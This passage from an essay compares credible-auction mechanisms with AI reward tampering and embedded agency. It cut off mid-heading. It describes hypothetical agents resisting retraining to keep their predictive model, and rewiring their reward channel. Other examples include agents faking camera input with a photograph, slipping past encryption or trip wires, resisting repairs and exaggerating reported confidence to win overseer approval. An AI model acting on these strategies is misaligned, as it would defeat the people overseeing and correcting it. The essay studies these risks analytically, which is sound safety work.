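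A history-based reward doesn't protect the reward function itself. Once the agent has installed a new function, the old one can no longer penalise it, so designers would also need to protect the reward function.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* suggests a more practical remedy. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and its utility depends on the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs. He judges that they are content in the kitchen even when he can't see them, and watching a film doesn't change that judgment.

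In one of his examples, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent predicts the variable at each step and scores 1 if it is right. By watching, it can be sure of three predictions in every four and has an even chance of guessing the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. It could feed itself false observations, but its model predicts that it would then lose track of the variable and average only 0.5. The agent leaves its sensor alone because its score depends on the variable as the model represents it, and false observations only make the model's estimate worse.

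Hibbard offers two examples, not a general proof. He also notes that in a perfectly predictable environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, and so loses its reason to keep its sensors clear.

The reward itself has to depend on the agent's beliefs, because an agent that only consults its beliefs when choosing actions may still tamper with its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising the reward it receives will rewire its reward channel whenever it can, if the rewired channel gives a higher reward than any genuine one. This holds whatever the agent believes, even if it bases its decisions on its entire history.

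### The predictive model as a new target

When an agent's reward depends on its beliefs, the agent can also have an incentive to protect or alter the way its model stores them. For example, a delivery robot's model might store its beliefs as two numbers, the probability that a parcel has arrived and the probability that it hasn't, with the first number as the reward. If the robot is 90% sure that the parcel has arrived, its belief is (0.9, 0.1) and its reward is 0.9. If engineers then retrain the model and the new version happens to store the numbers in the opposite order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9) and the reward falls to 0.1. The robot would now get more reward by keeping the parcel away from its destination.

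A TI-considering robot would foresee this and might resist retraining, even if the new model were more accurate. Everitt and colleagues claim (claim 8) that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, if its reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the robot could also change its reward function, it might accept the new model and swap the numbers in the reward function to match.

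A TI-ignoring robot plans as though it will always use its present model. This removes the path from its actions through the later model to its present reward, and the ninth claim is that, under the same two assumptions, the robot has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. Its designers must also make it plan as though its later selves will not learn about the world from the new model. The robot would let the engineers retrain it but would not warn them that the numbers had changed places, so they would have to check the reward function each time they updated the model.

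According to Everitt and colleagues, belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent might collect reward by forming beliefs that the function misinterprets. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, since a belief can't contain information that the history lacks. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that any learned model is only an approximation, whose errors become errors in the agent's utility function.

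The reading problem is hardest for large neural networks, which don't store their beliefs as labelled numbers. Hibbard's method requires designers to specify something, such as a named person's health, and then find what corresponds to it in the learned model. If nothing does, the agent fails. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies small cases of falsified reports and hidden observations, has a similar limitation. Its guarantee about an agent's behaviour holds only if the agent's decisions depend on its input through an internal description of the situation, such as who needs help and what an action would do to them. Whether large models form such descriptions is still unknown.

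## Replacing the trusted auctioneer with cryptography or protected hardware

The ascending auction and the TI-ignoring agent are safeguards that depend on what the potential cheat wants. Cryptographers and hardware designers try to build safeguards that depend less on this. An auctioneer's greed matters much less if she can't read the bids before committing to her own, or can't alter the program that picks the winner.

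This approach would help the second-price auction most. Hiding Ann's bid of 100 until the auctioneer can no longer invent a rival bid of 99 would relax the trilemma between static, strategy-proof and credible auctions.

### Committing to a bid without showing it

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The bidder combines a bid with a random number, called a pad, and sends the result. Later the bidder reveals the bid and the pad, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check them. A good scheme is hiding, meaning no one can learn anything about the bid from the result, and binding, meaning the bidder can't open it as a different bid.

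Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, give the Pedersen scheme as an example. To illustrate it with small numbers, suppose every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The person receiving the commitment secretly chooses a power, say 8, and announces the remainder of 2⁸ = 256, which is 3. To commit to a bid of 5, Ann picks a pad of 4, calculates 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2592 and sends the remainder, 16.

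Nobody can learn anything about Ann's bid from the number 16, because every bid from 0 to 10 gives 16 with some pad. A bid of 2, for example, gives 16 with a pad of 3. To switch her bid to 2, Ann would have to find that pad, which means working out the secret power 8. She could do that here by trying every possibility, but nobody has found a feasible way to do it on existing computers when the primes are large enough.

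In the basic scheme, anyone who sees the commitment 16 can halve it to get 8, which is a commitment to a bid of 4 with the same pad. A cheat could therefore commit to a bid one below somebody else's without knowing either bid, then open the commitment after the original bidder reveals the pad. Ferreira and Weinberg assume a scheme that prevents this, for example by adding digital signatures.

### Fining bids that nobody reveals

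Ferreira and Weinberg's deferred revelation auction uses commitments in two rounds:

1. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment, and the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to every bidder.
2. Each bidder reveals their bid and pad, and the auctioneer forwards these too.
3. Any bid that nobody reveals counts as zero. If all the bidders' values come from the same distribution, the highest revealed bid above the reserve wins and pays the reserve or the next-highest revealed bid, whichever is larger.
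4. Anyone who hid a bid pays a fine to the winner.

Later versions collect the fine in advance as collateral, which a bidder loses by failing to reveal a bid.

The auctioneer can still invent bidders, but she must fix their bids before she sees anyone else's. If she had to reveal all of them, a fake bid of 0.6 would only act as a reserve of 0.6, which wouldn't help her because the auction already uses the reserve that earns the most. But she can keep a fake bid hidden. The auction can't wait for missing bids, because one lost connection or one saboteur would stall the sale. It can't start again either, because the auctioneer has seen the real bids. Counting hidden bids as zero keeps the sale moving, but it lets her choose which fake bids to use.

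In Ferreira and Weinberg's example, a single buyer values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the reserve is 1. An honest auctioneer earns 1. A dishonest auctioneer commits to a fake bid of 2. If the buyer reveals a bid of 2, the auctioneer reveals the fake bid, and the buyer wins the tie and pays 2. If the buyer reveals a bid of 1, the auctioneer hides the fake bid and charges 1. The table shows the same example with fines.

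| | Buyer's value is 2 | Buyer's value is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest auctioneer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fake bid, no fine | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fake bid, fine of 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Fake bid, fine of 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A fine of 1 removes the gain. The threshold is just as sharp when the buyer's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best reserve is then 1/2, and an honest auctioneer earns 0.25 on average. Suppose the fine is 0.4 and the auctioneer plants a fake bid of 0.55. She collects 0.55 from the 45% of buyers who value the item above that. For the 5% whose values fall between 0.5 and 0.55, she hides the fake bid, collects 0.5 and pays the fine. She averages 0.2525, slightly more than she would earn honestly. With a fine of 0.5, her average falls to 0.2475, which is less than she would earn honestly.

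### When no fine is large enough

Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a fine equal to the reserve is enough whenever the distribution of values has a monotone hazard rate, meaning that a bidder's virtual value rises at least as fast as their value. Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 meet this condition, because the virtual value 2*v* − 1 rises twice as fast as *v*.

The key step in the proof bounds what the auctioneer earns from sales she can complete only by hiding a fake bid. She keeps at most *v* minus the fine from a buyer with value *v*. If the fine equals the reserve, the condition guarantees that this is no more than the buyer's virtual value, which is what a sale to that buyer already contributes to expected revenue in the best honest auction.

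The fine fails when a few buyers have enormous values. Suppose the probability that a buyer's value exceeds *x* is 1/*x*, for any *x* above 1. Every price earns 1 on average, because an item priced at 100, for example, sells one time in a hundred. If the fine is 10 per hidden bid, the auctioneer can plant fake bids of 90, 810 and 7,290. When the buyer bids below 90, she reveals all the fakes and sells nothing. When the buyer bids more, she reveals the fakes the buyer has beaten and hides the rest. She sells to one buyer in 90, but averages about 2.57 after fines. A larger fine doesn't help, because she can raise the fake bids in proportion. Planting more of them increases her profit without limit.

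Some distributions fall between these cases, with a virtual value that rises steadily but more slowly than the value. For these, Ferreira and Weinberg can limit the gain from cheating to a small fraction of revenue, but the fine has to grow with the number of bidders. If no buyer's value can exceed a known maximum, a fine above that maximum always works, though bidders might then have to put up collateral worth more than the item.

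Cryptography therefore stops the auctioneer from changing a bid but doesn't force her to reveal one. Ferreira and Weinberg rely on a financial incentive to make her do so, which works only if she cares about the money.

Their auction also weakens the bidders' guarantee a little. Truthful bidding is guaranteed to be Ann's best choice only if the others reveal their bids. A rival could commit to a very high bid and reveal it unless Ann's commitment matched one particular bid and pad. Ann would then do best to send that commitment, whatever the item was worth to her.

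Ferreira and Weinberg's auction works without identifying the bidders. Many older protocols let a group compute a result jointly without revealing their inputs, but they assume that most participants are honest. Ferreira and Weinberg point out that an online auctioneer could break this assumption by creating thousands of fake participants. In their design, each fake participant adds another bid, and the auctioneer pays another fine for each bid it hides.

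### Selling many items on a public ledger

When an auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately, she can finish both rounds with one bidder before she sends another the list of commitments. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) moves the auction to a public ledger, such as a blockchain, where everybody sees the same messages. A program on the ledger holds the collateral, destroys the collateral of anyone who hides a bid, and picks the winners.

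With many items, the auctioneer has new ways to cheat. For example, she could announce eleven tickets when she has ten, as long as one of her fake bids wins the extra one. Ganesh and Zhang prove that, with monotone hazard rates, collateral equal to the largest reserve still deters such cheating if the permitted sets of winners form a matroid. In a matroid, any part of a permitted set is also permitted, and a smaller permitted set can always be enlarged with some member of a larger one and remain permitted. The permitted sets form a matroid in a sale of ten identical tickets, one per person, and in a sale with a quota for each region. With larger collateral, the auction is also credible when virtual values rise more slowly than values.

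The proof requires that hiding a fake bid never raises a real bidder's price. This can fail without the matroid condition, for example when Ann wants only a pair of tickets and Ben and Carl want one each. Suppose two tickets are for sale, Ann bids 10, Ben bids 12 and Carl is a fake who bids 4. Ignoring reserves, Ben pays 6 if the auctioneer reveals Carl's bid, because Ben's payment and Carl's bid together need only match Ann's 10. Ben pays 10 if the auctioneer hides Carl's bid. Ganesh and Zhang show that the auction is not credible for any restriction on winners other than a matroid.

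They assume that everyone can see the ledger and that the auctioneer hands over the goods once the winners have paid. A program can transfer a digital token, but it can't make anyone deliver a painting. Real ledgers also have operators who are paid to run them, and Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, note that these payments create complicated incentives. If an operator could keep Ann's bid off the ledger until after the deadline, she would lose both the item and her collateral.

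### Envelopes instead of a mediator

Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2008), in *Perfect Implementation of Normal-Form Mechanisms*, want to keep bids secret even after the sale. They look for a mediator who learns nothing and does everything in public, so that the bidders can check each step.

One simple procedure uses a grid of envelopes. If Ann and Ben each have ten possible bids, the mediator publicly puts the outcome for each pair of bids in its own envelope, 100 in all. Ann secretly rearranges the rows so that the row for her bid comes first, Ben does the same with the columns, and the mediator opens the top-left envelope. But Ben might peek inside the envelopes and work out Ann's bid. The grid can also become too large to build, since bids of 150 binary digits each would require more envelopes than there are elementary particles in the universe.

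Izmalkov and colleagues avoid both problems by calculating with binary digits, as a computer does. A sequence of five envelopes represents one digit. To combine two digits, the mediator shuffles and opens envelopes in a fixed public routine that produces five new envelopes holding the result, without revealing either digit. Four operations (AND, NOT, copying a digit and tossing a coin) are enough to compute any outcome function. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the function's complexity.

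The bidders hand in their envelopes once, at the start, and do nothing more. A seller could still enter a fake bid, but she could not withdraw it later, so it would act only as a reserve price and no fine would be needed.

The procedure requires opaque, identical envelopes and a machine that shuffles them secretly and at random, which is roughly what people already rely on for lotteries and secret ballots. Izmalkov and colleagues argue that some physical assumptions like these are unavoidable even with a trustworthy mediator, and that strengthening them removes the bidders' need to trust people. The bidders must still watch the mediator and object if a step goes wrong. Izmalkov and colleagues present the work as theory, and shuffling envelopes would be far too slow for an advertising auction that lasts milliseconds.

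They reject the idea of giving the bids to a computer, asking, "Whose computer should the players choose?" A manufacturer can hide extra functions in a computer, and outsiders can sometimes infer the data it is processing from its electricity use.

### Proving that a secret rule is fair

Sellers may have secrets too, and Canetti and colleagues design a way for a seller to commit to a secret rule without a trusted third party. They illustrate the risk of relying on one with a story about the poet Goethe, who wanted to know what a publisher would pay for one of his works. He gave his lawyer a sealed minimum price, and the publisher was to make an offer without knowing it. The lawyer leaked the price, and the publisher offered exactly that amount.

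They use zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose Carl wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Carl then says whether Ben swapped them, and they repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Carl could only guess, and his chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If he is right every time, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he never learns what colour either ball is.

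In Canetti and colleagues' protocol, the seller first commits to a secret rule and proves in zero knowledge that the rule is incentive compatible and that nobody loses by taking part. The buyer then reports a value, and the seller announces the outcome with a second proof that it follows from the committed rule. If the secret price is 5 and the buyer reports 3, the buyer learns only that the price is above 3. If a rule charged buyers nine-tenths of their reported value, they would gain by reporting less, so the seller would have almost no chance of convincing them that the rule is incentive compatible.

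The guarantee assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard and that cheats don't have extraordinary computing power, and it allows a tiny chance of error. Canetti and colleagues compare it to the lock icon in a web browser, which depends on the same conditions. Most people can't check the mathematics behind the icon, but they trust software that a reputable organisation has written and independent experts have audited. Unlike Goethe's lawyer, the auditors never hold the secret. A smartwatch can do the calculations in the simplest examples.

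These proofs show that the outcome follows from the rule and the reports, but not that a real bidder sent each report. An auctioneer who could add a report after reading the others would need another restraint, such as collateral.

### Protected hardware

Some processors can isolate a program from the rest of the machine, including from the machine's owner. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains that such hardware keeps the program's data private, prevents tampering while the program runs and can let outsiders verify which program is running. Ann and Ben could confirm that the program runs an ordinary second-price auction, send it encrypted bids and receive only the result. The program could then delete the losing bids so that the auctioneer could not exploit them later.

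The program must also run only once. If the auctioneer could run it repeatedly on the same bids, she could add a fake bid of 80, then 110, then 95, and so on until she worked out Ann's bid of 100. Schlegel and Sun describe one-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets, as the way to prevent this.

This design comes close to the textbook "centre" that applies a fixed rule and has no interests. But the bidders now have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the chip's proof is worthless if the chip is not genuine. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on protected hardware, and Schlegel and Sun describe countermeasures that reduce the risk without eliminating it.

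| Design | What it prevents | What the bidders still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments with fines | Inventing a bid after seeing the others, or hiding one for free | Hard mathematical problems, a suitable distribution of values and someone to collect the fine |
| Auction on a public ledger | Telling different bidders different things | The ledger's operators, as well as the mathematics and the collateral |
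| Public envelope procedure | Reading or altering a bid | Opaque envelopes, a fair shuffle and people watching |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Changing or misapplying a secret rule | Hard mathematical problems, audited software and genuine bidders |
| Protected hardware | Reading bids or altering the program | The chip's maker and its resistance to attack |

### Locking up an agent's reward process

Designers could protect an AI agent's reward process with similar tools. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the computer storing the reward values is part of the agent's environment, even if the theory assumes the agent can't tamper with them. Isolation and encryption are attempts to prevent that tampering in practice.

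*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists the parts an agent might attack: the feedback that trains the reward function, the observations it uses, its code and the memory that holds its result. Cryptography protects some of these better than others. A cryptographic commitment to the approved code would let people detect changes to it, and encryption could protect feedback on its way from the user. Neither would reveal that the agent had put a photograph in front of the camera or misled the user before they sent feedback.

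Everitt and colleagues doubt that such defences can keep pace with agents. That may be too pessimistic about the mathematics alone, since Canetti and colleagues stress that honest users need only modest computing power to protect themselves against vastly more powerful adversaries. But Everitt and colleagues seem to be right about the rest of the system, because an agent could get around the encryption by finding a software bug or by targeting the sensors and people that supply the information. A more capable agent is likely to find more of these weaknesses.

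Fines don't transfer easily to reward processes either. A fine can deter an auctioneer from hiding a bid because she can't create the money she would lose, but an agent that has taken control of its reward can cancel any penalty applied to that reward.

The browser lock suggests that a barrier can be useful without being perfect. It may stop weaker agents and delay stronger ones long enough for people to notice. The same reasoning supports locked evaluators, which keep scoring programs out of the reach of language-model agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also proposes trip wires, which are plausible weaknesses that designers leave in deliberately. An agent with the right values would not exploit them, and designers would stop any agent that did. The paper warns that a capable enough agent might recognise the trap and do harm in some less obvious way.

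The comparison with browsers is weaker when the agent itself is the attacker. Reinforcement learning can reward an agent for every security gap it finds, whereas browser engineers don't train the eavesdroppers they defend against. Engineers can also repair a browser after a breach, but an agent that controlled its reward process might resist repairs.

Barriers are more promising for a TI-ignoring agent, which has no reason to look for gaps in them. Encryption and protected hardware would then only have to keep out human attackers, which is much closer to what browser encryption already does.

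## The argument that every larger model leaves something out

Every safeguard described so far depends on something that no one in its model can change. The tax law depends on an inspector who reports the evasions they find, the ascending auction depends on bidders who know what they have paid, and protected hardware depends on an honest chip maker. The TI-ignoring agent depends on nobody else reading its reward function and reacting to it. A sceptic can argue that every larger model will also leave something out, because a real auctioneer or AI agent will always have some action the modeller did not think of.

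### What a longer list of actions proves

In the earlier tax example, the trader earned 3 by paying and averaged 2 by evading when the inspector proved three cases in four, so paying was an equilibrium. Suppose the trader can also evade and give the inspector a bribe of 1 to keep quiet. The trader then earns 5 − 1 = 4, so paying is no longer the best choice.

The same relation holds between any legal game and the true game that contains it. If no player can gain by switching to any action in the larger game, none can gain by switching to a legal action. An equilibrium of the larger game that uses only legal actions is therefore also an equilibrium of the smaller game, but the reverse can fail, as it does with the bribe. Adding actions to a model strengthens its guarantee, but the guarantee rules out every profitable deviation only if the model includes every action the players can take.

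Akbarpour and Li prove a similar result about what bidders tell each other. Suppose that after the sale, bidders in each group tell each other what they saw, so the auctioneer must give each group one story that fits all of it. The middleman who told the buyer that the table cost 60, and the seller that it sold for 50, would be caught if the two talked. Larger groups leave the auctioneer fewer undetectable lies, so an auction that is credible when bidders share little stays credible when they share more, but one that is credible only because bidders share a lot may not be credible when they share less.

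Adding innocent explanations has the opposite effect. An auctioneer cannot make an auction credible by choosing at random among sets of rules that are not credible, because each set gives her another innocent explanation for whatever a bidder sees.

The sceptic's argument matters because models leave out realistic possibilities as well as far-fetched ones. In a footnote, Akbarpour and Li point out that they have ruled out an auctioneer who raises money by hiring pickpockets, or who sells one object to several bidders by making counterfeit copies. Both exclusions follow from their assumption that each bidder knows how much they paid and whether they received the object. But their basic model also assumes that everyone knows the seller's cost, and many real sellers know things about their costs that buyers don't.

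### A seller whose cost is secret

A homeowner may have private reasons to keep the house, and an online seller may have an offer from elsewhere. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, add this kind of opportunity cost to Akbarpour and Li's model and find that the best first-price auction is no longer credible.

In their example, Ann and Ben each value an object at either 1 or 2, with equal probability. The seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7, and only she knows which. If her cost is 0, the best first-price auction has a reserve of 1, and each bidder may bid 1 or 5/3. If her cost is 0.7, the reserve is 2, and each bidder may bid 2 or not bid.

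Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and she calls Ann first. Ann values the object at 2 and bids 5/3. An honest seller would offer Ben the same two bids and collect 5/3 whatever he said. A dishonest seller tells Ben that the reserve is 2. If he values the object at 2, he pays 2, and if he doesn't, she sells to Ann for 5/3. She averages 11/6 instead of 5/3. Ben hears exactly what an honest seller with a cost of 0.7 would have told him, and if Ann loses, she thinks somebody outbid her.

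The bidders in Akbarpour and Li's model would notice this lie, because they all know the correct reserve. When the reserve depends on the seller's secret cost, she has an innocent explanation for each possible cost. In the long run she doesn't profit from this, because Ann learns to expect that her bid will become Ben's reserve and bids less. The seller ends up worse off than if she could commit to the rules.

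In this small example, the seller could avoid the problem by always setting a reserve of 2, which earns just as much. This doesn't work when values and costs can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because the best reserve then always rises with the cost. Banchio and colleagues prove that the seller in such an auction has a profitable undetectable lie with probability 1, whatever her cost and whatever the bidders are willing to pay.

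The seller tells the last bidder that the reserve is higher than it really is if somebody has already bid above it, and slightly lower if nobody has. Suppose there are two bidders, Ann and Ben, and the seller's cost is 0.2, so the reserve should be 0.6. Ann has declined to bid. If the seller honestly tells Ben that the reserve is 0.6, she can expect a profit of about 0.172. If she pretends that her cost is 0.06 and tells him that the reserve is 0.53, she can expect about 0.175. The lower reserve makes Ben more likely to buy, and he still bids more than he needs to because he thinks he has to beat Ann.

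### How much the secret costs

Under the trilemma, only one optimal sealed-bid auction is credible. Banchio and colleagues prove that when the seller's cost is private, no static auction can be both optimal and credible, even if it is designed to hide the cost until all the bids are in.

They also work out which static auctions are still credible when only winners pay and the rules treat all bidders alike. The seller must sell to the highest bidder or, if the best bid is no higher than her cost, keep the object. She must also give everybody the same list of permitted bids, whatever her cost. If a high-cost seller allowed a top bid of 0.9 and a low-cost seller allowed only 0.8, a low-cost seller who already had a bid of 0.8 would offer the last bidder the high-cost seller's list, since she could lose nothing by it. The top bids must therefore match. The same argument applies to how often bidders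 make the top bid, to the next bid down, and so on through the list.

The loss implied by the impossibility theorem can be small. In one of the paper's examples, there are two bidders with values between 0 and 1, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.5. Allowing any bid from 0.625 upwards earns an average profit of 0.246. Also allowing a bid of 0.5, which the high-cost seller refuses, earns 0.263. A seller whom everybody trusted would earn about 0.266 by setting the best reserve for each cost, so the credible auction with the extra bid loses only about 1% of the profit.

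The ascending auction is still both optimal and credible, as long as the starting price is the best one for the seller's cost. In a first-price auction, a seller who has received a high bid from Ann can't go back to her for more, so the seller tries to get a higher price from Ben. In an ascending auction, the seller can go back to Ann, and it is in the seller's interest to ask Ben whether he will beat Ann's price and then let the two compete.

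The Dutch auction doesn't do as well. Suppose three bidders each value the object at 1 or 2 and the seller's cost is 0.7, so the price should never fall below 2. Two bidders have declined to pay 2. If the seller holds the third to that price, her average profit is 0.65. Suppose she instead tells him that her cost is 0 and lets the price fall towards 1. If he values the object at 2, he claims it at about 1.86 because he fears that a rival will claim it first. If he values it at 1, he pays 1. Her average profit rises to about 0.73.

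### Repairs and the gaps they leave

A seller can restore the credibility of a first-price auction with a public announcement. If she announces her reserve to all the bidders before she talks to any of them, she can't give any of them a different one later. Announcing a deadline is also enough. If she accepts bids only at noon on Sunday, she can tell bidders the reserve privately beforehand, because she learns nothing before the bids arrive that would tempt her to change it. The regulators who sell radio spectrum in the United States and Canada publish all the bids and the bidders' names after the auction. Banchio and colleagues say that publishing them would make even a second-price auction credible, unless the auctioneer can invent bidders.

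Public announcements don't suit every sale. A seller may want to keep the sale secret, and losing bidders may not want anyone to know what they offered. Announcements also can't rule out a secret deal the seller made beforehand.

Suppose the seller in the example with Ann and Ben has a cost of 0. Before announcing the reserve, she makes Ann a private offer. If Ann bids 1, the sale will go ahead as usual. If Ann bids 1.48, the seller will announce a reserve of 2, and if Ben doesn't pay it, she will quietly sell to Ann for 1.48.

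| When Ann values the object at 2 | Usual sale | Secret deal |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's average gain | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Seller's average revenue | 1.67 | 1.74 |

Ben loses from the deal. If he also values the object at 2, he has to pay 2 for it instead of having an even chance of getting it for 5/3. Ann knows about the lie, so it is not a safe deviation in Akbarpour and Li's sense, but she has no reason to report it.

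Banchio and colleagues call an auction strongly credible if it also rules out deals like this one. The ascending auction meets this standard, and the first-price auction can fail it, even with public announcements. But their test allows the seller to approach only one bidder, and only before hearing from the others. They also don't study repeated sales, where Ann might worry that the seller will do the same to her next time.

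Akbarpour and Li's model also assumes that Ann will object if the auctioneer charges her more than she bid. Sornwanee (2026), in *Very Credible Auction*, questions this. He is concerned with online platforms, which collect information from users and set prices much later, perhaps through another company. In the earlier first-price auction, Ann valued the painting at 100 and bid 50. A seller who knows that bidders offer half their value can work out that Ann values the painting at 100 and offer it to her for 99. Ann can see that this breaks the rules, but she gains 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so any threat to refuse is hard to believe.

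Sornwanee therefore treats bids only as messages. After reading them, the seller picks one bidder and names any price, which that bidder can accept or reject. An auction is very credible if it is an equilibrium of this game. The first-price auction with several bidders is credible but not very credible, because a bid that reveals Ann's value lets the seller charge her exactly that value.

With only one bidder, whose value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the price must be 1/2 regardless of what the bidder says. If one message led to a lower price, the bidder would send it whatever their value, and the seller would learn nothing from it. With two bidders, the seller could also ignore the messages and offer the object to one of them for 1/2. This equilibrium earns only 0.25 on average, compared with 0.417 for the best auction with a trusted seller.

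More gradual communication might do better. In an ascending auction with the right reserve, the seller has no reason to ask Ann for more than the price at which Ben quit, so she would offer Ann that price even if Ann were free to accept a higher one. The ascending auction may therefore work here too, although Sornwanee's model allows only one round of messages and so does not cover it.

Sornwanee adds his own assumption that a seller whose offer is rejected can't make another. If she could then offer a lower price, a patient bidder might reject the first offer and wait.

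### Agents that are part of the world they act on

AI researchers face a similar difficulty. Everitt and colleagues let the agent influence its reward process, but they kept the agent itself mostly outside the environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what this leaves out by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and nothing in the game can change how he thinks. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no fixed screen or controller and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Because she is smaller than the world, she can't hold an accurate model of all of it in her head.

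Everitt and colleagues recognise that reward tampering is one of the problems that Emmy faces and Alexei doesn't. But their diagrams still resemble Alexei's game in some ways. They assume that the agent can "freely select" its actions at well-defined moments. They also let the agent change the reward parameter Θ, but not the rule that makes it judge the future by the current value of Θ. In a real machine that rule is also code, and a hacker or a faulty upgrade could change it and turn a TI-ignoring agent back into a standard one.

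Emmy's choices are harder to model than Alexei's because they are facts about her world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so earns more, and otherwise it takes the $10.

The trouble comes from the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". If a proof of this existed, the agent would find it and take the 5. Both halves of the sentence would then be true, the second because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove that this is so. By Löb's theorem, any sentence with this property has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

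Practical AI systems don't choose by searching for proofs about themselves, so this example doesn't predict how they will behave. But it shows that models of reward tampering depend on an unstated assumption that an agent can correctly evaluate an action it will not take. Agents in these models need this ability to compare a future in which they tamper with one in which they don't.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to prove what goes wrong when an agent treats itself as part of the world. They start from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every environment a computer program could produce and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Like Alexei, AIXI has a way of choosing that nothing in its environment can overwrite. In their variant, joint AIXI, the agent predicts its own actions and observations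 together, as the output of a single process.

The test uses about the simplest environment possible, where the reward at each step is 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes sure of this rule. An adversary has to choose those actions, though, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling its predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1 also lets it learn any deterministic environment.

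A different variant, reflective AIXI, avoids these failures by using a special oracle to reason about agents as powerful as itself. But it still has unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter can't say how it would handle improving itself. Other models of embedded agents also keep something fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) begins with agents that satisfy a "grain of truth" condition, meaning roughly that they give some weight to the truth from the start. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an agent smaller than its world can count on this. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as a program that its environment runs, yet still describes the agent by its inputs and outputs, the fixed channels that Emmy lacks.

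### Guessing what the reward stands for

An agent may also be unable to tell its reward signal from what the signal stands for. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne examine this problem in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Suppose that in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a camera counts the diamonds in the goal area and the agent receives the count as its reward. The agent might conclude that diamonds earn reward, or that images of diamonds do. Both theories fit everything the agent has seen as long as nobody interferes with the camera, so more experience of this kind can't show which is right.

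The agent can settle the question by holding a photograph in front of the camera. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 per step by honest work. The experiment takes 10 steps, so the agent gives up 6 in reward. If the images determine the reward, the agent can then earn the maximum of 1 on each of the other 990 steps, which is 396 more than honest work would earn. The experiment is worth trying if the agent gives the second theory a probability of more than about 1.5%.

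Current-reward-function optimisation avoids this problem, but only if designers can give the agent the query access described earlier.

Models of how people oversee AI can assume that the overseer sticks to a rule, much as auction theorists used to assume of the auctioneer. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that reports how confident it is before acting, and an overseer who approves the action only if the confidence is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the agent's true chance of success is 70%. Reporting 80% brings an inaccuracy penalty of 0.1 squared, or 0.01. If approval is worth 1 to the agent, it will exaggerate unless inaccuracy counts for at least 100 times as much as approval. The paper lets the overseer choose the best approval rule in response, but assumes that the overseer then sticks to it.

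### What each model still assumes

The table sets out what each model stopped taking for granted and what it assumes instead.

| Model | What earlier models fixed | What someone can now change | What the model still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurwicz's true game | People choose only legal actions | Whether they obey the law | The modeller has listed the illegal actions that matter |
| Akbarpour and Li | The auctioneer follows the rules | Anything that no single bidder would notice | Bidders know what they paid and received, and everyone knows the seller's cost |
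| Banchio and colleagues | Everyone knows the seller's cost | What the seller claims about her cost | The seller makes no secret deals, or approaches only one bidder before hearing from the others |
| Sornwanee | Bidders refuse to pay more than they bid | The price, after the bids arrive | The seller makes only one offer |
| Everitt and colleagues, on reward functions | The reward function stays the same | The reward parameter Θ | The reward function is private and state-based and, for some agents, uninformative |
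| Everitt and colleagues, on sensors | The reward function sees the true state | What the sensor reports | The reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly |
| Lovén and colleagues | The agent reports its confidence honestly | The report and the approval rule | The overseer keeps to the approval rule |
| Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI | The agent's actions come from outside the world | The agent's actions, which follow the same rules as everything else | The agent has unlimited computing power |

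### Whether anything is gained

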